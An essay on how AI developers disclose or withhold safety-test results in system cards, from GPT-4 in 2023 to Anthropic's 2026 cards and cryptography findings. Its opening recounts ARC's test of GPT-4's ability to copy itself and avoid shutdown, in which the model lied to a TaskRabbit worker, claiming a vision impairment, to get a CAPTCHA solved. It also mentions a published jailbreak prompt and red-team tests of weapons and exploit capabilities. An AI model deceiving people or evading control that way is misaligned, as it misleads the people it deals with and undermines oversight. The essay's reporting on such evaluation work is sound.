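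Security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could draft realistic phishing emails if someone supplied background about the target.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at these tasks. In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.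 OpenAI acknowledged that nobody could reliably judge the released model until ARC had tested that version and done the further training.

OpenAI picked the examples in the GPT-4 system card by hand and edited the most hazardous ones. In a prompt asking how to make a dangerous chemical at home, it replaced the chemical's name with a placeholder, and it left the early model's answer out of the main text. It also removed the address of a website selling unlicensed guns. The section on weapons contained one exchange, about where to find published genetic sequences, and OpenAI noted that the information was already online and not specific enough to be dangerous. One tester had linked GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, modifying molecules and ordering chemicals. OpenAI printed the tester's instructions to the model, but the example started from a leukaemia drug.

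The GPT-4 system card disclosed other material more freely, including samples of extremist recruitment posts and a working prompt that bypassed the released model's safeguards. OpenAI described this as one of the most effective methods of bypassing them at the time. The card also gave more precise figures for the model's safeguards than for its dangers. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for prohibited content, but gave no comparable figure for the model's ability to help with weapons or hacking.

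OpenAI also asked whether launching GPT-4 would speed up competitors and lead them to neglect safety. It recruited forecasters with good track records, who predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce this effect. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait longer. It doubted that quiet publicity achieves much once people can try a striking new capability. The forecasts could have provided rare quantitative evidence about an attention hazard, but OpenAI did not report how large the predicted reductions were.

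### What the technical report left out

The system card formed part of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contained almost nothing about how to build the model. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training method, the computing power used to train it and how its dataset was constructed, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Less than two years earlier, the Partnership on AI had advised researchers to report computing power. OpenAI included a chart of performance against computing power but set GPT-4's total to 1, so readers could see that performance was predictable without learning how much computing power was used. Outsiders had to guess at the missing details, and *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) extrapolated from other models to estimate that GPT-4 had about 1.1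 trillion parameters.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it sold access to the model, kept the method secret and described dozens of tests. With GPT-2 in 2019, it had withheld the model, published much of the method and had few test details to offer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the company withheld GPT-4's method mainly because of competition, and that safety would become important as models grew more capable. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, quotes him telling The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Mollman suggested another motive, that describing the training data might expose OpenAI to copyright claims. The secrecy can also be defended as caution, because students had rebuilt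 GPT-2 largely from what OpenAI had published, and withholding GPT-4's method made repeating this harder.

OpenAI had given its reasons, as Crootof had urged developers to do in 2019. But it gave the same two reasons for everything it withheld. Safety is a plausible reason for withholding a training method but a much weaker one for refusing to describe the data at all. OpenAI said it would show more technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh its reasons against the value of disclosure.

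Sutskever also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. That did not happen, and in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the weights of a strong model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was "on the wrong side of history" on openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025).

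### From habit to promise

OpenAI wrote the GPT-4 card voluntarily. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would publish a report with every significant new model, covering safety tests, limitations and risks to society. The promise applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, with GPT-4 listed as an example.

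Companies then began to publish safety frameworks stating which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* lists the four risks the company initially tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The frameworks gave system cards a more regular structure, because a company could report results against categories it had already announced. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that by 2024 the company was testing models under its framework and using more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages.

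At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to be open about how they applied them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. However, the scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may act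 better or worse than its framework suggests.

### Three late or missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But Google opened the model to free users within days. It published a short card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, criticised how little the card contained, and Google added more in later documents. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

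OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. OpenAI did have stronger models by then, but GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, which the companies had used as a yardstick for the "current" frontier in their 2023 promise. The exemption therefore depends on whether "current" refers to 2023 or to the time of a model's release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noted that system cards were voluntary, so the decision was OpenAI's to make. A month later, OpenAI opened a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1. The results covered matters such as refusals and factual errors but did not amount to a full system card.

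xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July with no report on safety testing. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results. Researchers at rival companies objected publicly, among them Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the omission reckless. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, with results from tests of biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge.

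By 2025, a missing card was embarrassing enough that companies made excuses or published late, and competitors felt entitled to complain. But none of the three companies delayed a launch to finish its card, and none faced a penalty. A card published weeks late can still help researchers, but it comes too late for a customer or government deciding on release day whether to worry about the model.

### Rules with legal force

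Disclosure now has legal backing in the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could fine their developers from 2 August 2026. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order cannot repeal a state law.

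| Rules | What companies publish | What may go only to governments | What companies may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 (voluntary) | A report on each significant new model | Companies promise to share information on risks, with no fixed list | Results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | A safety framework and an account of how they apply it | More detailed information, "as appropriate" | Anything that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
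| EU AI Act and code of practice, 2025 | A summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce severe risks | The full framework and model report; on request, the model's size and training computing power | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | A framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its catastrophic risks and any outside testing | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company; reports of serious safety incidents | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |

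California requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and summarise catastrophic risks. They can meet the reporting requirement with a system card, so the kind of document OpenAI had written voluntarily in 2023 became a recognised way to comply with the law. A company that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full version for five years. European regulators can obtain much of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report, including the model's size and the computing power used to train it, but the public has no right to see either figure.

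California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and the wording of the frameworks makes this worse, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise merely to consider a pause.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report no later than the day it deploys the model, but it leaves room for some of the excuses companies made in 2025. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment, and a company could try to describe an experimental release that way. OpenAI would need to change its defence of GPT-4.1, because California defines a frontier model by whether its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how the model compares with rivals. An outsider who wants to know whether a company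 owes the public a report therefore needs to know how much computing the training took, a figure OpenAI stopped publishing with GPT-4.

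## What system cards withhold and how outsiders can check it, 2023–2026

Companies that must report on their models may still withhold details that would endanger public safety if published, and they initially decide which details qualify. They usually publish what a test was meant to measure, the model's score and their conclusion about the risk. They often leave out the test questions, pathogen names, laboratory protocols and elicitation methods (the prompts, tools and extra training used to get a model's best performance).

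Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not offer to the public, is typical in what it discloses and withholds. In one test, Anthropic checked whether the model could design DNA that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. It disclosed the number of pathogens tested (ten), the result that would have caused concern, and the finding that the model could not reliably design DNA that both evaded screening and fitted together properly. It did not name the pathogens or print the designs.

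The argument for withholding such details is that a protocol could help someone directly, and a method for getting round a model's refusals could give access to other information it would normally withhold. Even a list of the steps where the model helped most would show an attacker what to ask. Nobody knows how many people would act on such details. In 2019, OpenAI monitored forums and found talk of misuse but no direct misuse.

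Readers of a system card may not be able to tell what a score means. As McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a low score may mean that the model lacks a skill, that testers prompted it badly, or that safeguards interfered. OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test into an open-ended one for its o3 model to make the test harder and more realistic. That was reasonable, but readers need to know exactly what changed before they can compare the result with other scores. In two tests of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, perhaps because removing the safeguards had damaged the model. Testing only the version without safeguards would have understated the danger.

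Omitting details about a test can also hide its weaknesses. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped a computational biology test because of new concerns about the test's tasks and scoring. Someone who had seen only the scores could hardly have spotted the problem, though Anthropic said the test had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments.

### The STREAM standard

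In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups. The team, which includes staff of the AI testing organisations METR and SecureBio, had consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
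|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the capability; which scores would raise or settle concern; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Version tested; safeguards active; prompts and tools used |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; margin of error; results under other conditions |
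| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion; how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some criteria are alternatives, since a developer has different things to explain depending on whether people or a model graded its test. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. For example, a developer gets half a point for stating the number and qualifications of the human experts who took the test, and the full point if it also explains how it recruited them.

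McCaslin and colleagues consider a report open to independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. But they grade the reporting, not the test, so a report on a badly designed test could get full marks if readers could see from it that the design was bad.

STREAM shows how to redact a sample question, using an invented example. The question asks for a protocol to enhance a trait of a pathogen, with the trait and the pathogen blacked out. The answer is almost entirely redacted, but notes in the gaps give the number of missing steps and their approximate length, such as four steps in about 600 words. A caption puts the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see what kind of task the model was given and how much detail a good answer needed, but they cannot check whether the answer was right.

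For material too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend third-party attestation. The developer gives the material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in the model report. The developer loses no points for keeping the material from the public. This is a good compromise if the outside body has the expertise and independence to criticise what it sees. A statement that it received the documents is worth much less than a statement that it found the test rigorous, and the public has to trust its judgement in either case.

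### Judging a virology trial from the outside

The Mythos Preview card gives a fairly detailed account of an uplift trial. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no expertise in biological weapons or defence, 16 hours each to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

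Twelve participants used Mythos Preview, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's previous best model), and six had only the internet. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote by itself averaged 4.0. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

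Readers cannot use STREAM to score this trial because McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions put to a model. They offer only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who run them. That guidance is still useful for deciding what to ask about the trial.

Anthropic's threat model for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but the trial's participants were far more qualified. Novices might gain more from the model because they know less, or gain less because they cannot spot its mistakes. The trial also only required participants to write a protocol. Anthropic acknowledged that carrying out even a perfect one would be difficult, and many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that paper exercises are realistic. The card does not name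 the exact virus, though a remark about the difficulty of the work reveals its genus.

The comparison group is harder to assess. It had six people, and Anthropic did not explain how it recruited participants or assigned them to groups. It said it measures uplift against the tools of 2023, but did not say how it kept the internet-only group from using the newer AI now built into search engines. In an earlier Anthropic trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than those using Opus 4.6, although they had four days instead of three. Chance or trial conditions could therefore account for some of Mythos Preview's lead of 2.3 failures.

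Anthropic stated its threshold clearly but did not say why it chose that figure or whether it did so before seeing the results. Mythos Preview missed the threshold in the virology trial but scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considered notable. The company concluded that it was hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people make known weapons, and applied safeguards anyway. The decision was cautious, but it is unclear what result in the virology trial would have changed it.

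The participants used an earlier version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Anthropic judged from automated tests that this version's capabilities were comparable to the final version's. Removing the safeguards was the right way to estimate what the model could do if someone defeated them, but it meant the trial could not measure how well they work. Anthropic described the Mythos Preview groups, but not the Opus 4.6 group, as using a "helpful-only" model. If Opus 4.6 refused some requests, part of the gap between the models came from refusals rather than a difference in ability. An outside body could have checked for refusals without publishing anything hazardous, but the biology chapter includes no attestation from one.

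### A system card without a public model

By 2026 companies normally published a system card when they launched a product. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, but it still published a card of more than 240 pages for the model. This was the first time the company had published a card without a general release.

The main reason was computer security. During testing, Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit overnight and found one finished in the morning. Defenders could use the same ability to find and fix flaws, so Anthropic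 gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for security work. It called the programme Project Glasswing, and hoped that partners would secure their systems before similar models became widely available.

Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low and noted that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. Its decision did not mean that it considered the model too dangerous for anyone outside the company to use.

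Carlini and colleagues explained how they tested the model and described in detail a few of the flaws it had found. They left out the more than 99% that were still unpatched, in keeping with coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic hired security professionals to check reports before sending them on, because a flood of unchecked reports would have overwhelmed the volunteers and companies who had to fix the flaws. The checks also slowed down the patching.

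Carlini and colleagues conceded that the omissions made some of their claims hard to verify, and published hash commitments for 15 documents. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly recover the document from the code or find a different document with the same code. Anthropic promised to replace each code with a link to the document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Readers could then recalculate the code to confirm that the document had existed unchanged since April.

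Until then a commitment proves very little because, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, the files could be empty. The 15 documents also cover only a handful of the thousands of serious flaws Anthropic said it had found. The deadline runs from the date of each report, so a flaw that no one has checked yet has no fixed publication date.

### GPT-2 again

The announcement revived the comparison with GPT-2 and the accusation of hype, because a company had again advertised a model's dangerous abilities while withholding the model from most of the people who might check those claims. Anthropic also stood to gain from looking both powerful and responsible. By September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to assure governments that their models were safe.

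Anthropic had much better evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019, when critics complained of a bullet-point list of risks. Outsiders could examine the flaws Mythos Preview had found that maintainers had already fixed, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. That difference is too large to dismiss, although the test left out some of the browser's normal defences and so does not show that the exploits would have worked against ordinary users.

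The evidence that Mythos Preview could do serious harm was strong, but the claim that it had found thousands of serious flaws is less secure, and the charge of hype applies better to that claim. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic used this result to estimate the severity of the rest. However, Anthropic paid the contractors, and the 198 were probably not a representative sample, because its process sent them the flaws that looked most severe.

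Withholding the model was also more useful than withholding GPT-2 had been, because defenders could use the time to patch their software. But Anthropic gave attackers a hint when Carlini and colleagues wrote that models already on sale could find serious flaws almost everywhere the team had looked. They were urging defenders to start using those models immediately, which was hard to do without also informing attackers.

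Anthropic intended to make such abilities public eventually. In April it planned to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, test them on a less capable model, and let security professionals apply for exemptions. It later released one model in two versions, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. OpenAI made a similar division in September. Axios reported that the company would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. When a model is split this way, it is more important for the system card to state which version produced each score, as STREAM requires, because a result from the restricted version is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer can do.

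### Flaws in the mathematics of encryption

Mythos Preview had found mistakes in how programmers implemented encryption, and Anthropic then began using it to look for flaws in the underlying mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described two new attacks. The first was on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents that was intended to withstand quantum computers. It reduced the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The second was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from the usual ten rounds of scrambling to seven. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still far from practical.

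Anthropic published both methods in full, with demonstration code for HAWK and the model's reasoning during the key step of the AES work. It had told HAWK's designers in June and had given the US government and industry partners advance copies. Publishing the methods carried little risk because nobody was using HAWK yet and the AES attack did not work on the full cipher. Cryptographers also depend on public attempts to break their systems. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking such systems, because the world was already replacing its older encryption.

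Both results were published in full, but the HAWK result is easier to check than the AES one. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack takes too much computation to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the method, which the model had found in a week. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that computer-checked proofs can help with such claims, but that experts often still have to check whether the theorem has been stated correctly.

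In July Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model broke encryption that people were using, and it had to answer that question within months. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected systems and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

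Ordinary vulnerability disclosure does not fit this case well because no single company can patch a mathematical weakness. Everyone who relies on the affected system has to replace it, as with the master-key flaw in locks. The two companies expected to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so a 135-day deadline would have been too short even for them.

Outsiders could not judge how serious the weaknesses were, and the government's announcements did not help. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint notice the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both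 statements could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. The companies' joint statement included no hash commitments.

The government reportedly wanted to restrict the research as well as its publication. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to stop this work and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause and wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. The companies mentioned no pause in their statement.

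Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, opposed slowing the research. She argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), but warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement. Her argument resembles the old one that another lab will soon publish the same thing, but she used it to defend looking for weaknesses rather than publishing every method of attack.

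Secrecy about the methods harms defenders less here than it usually would, because they can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attacks work. But the whole plan depends on the companies' assurance that those standards are free of the same weaknesses, which independent cryptographers cannot test.
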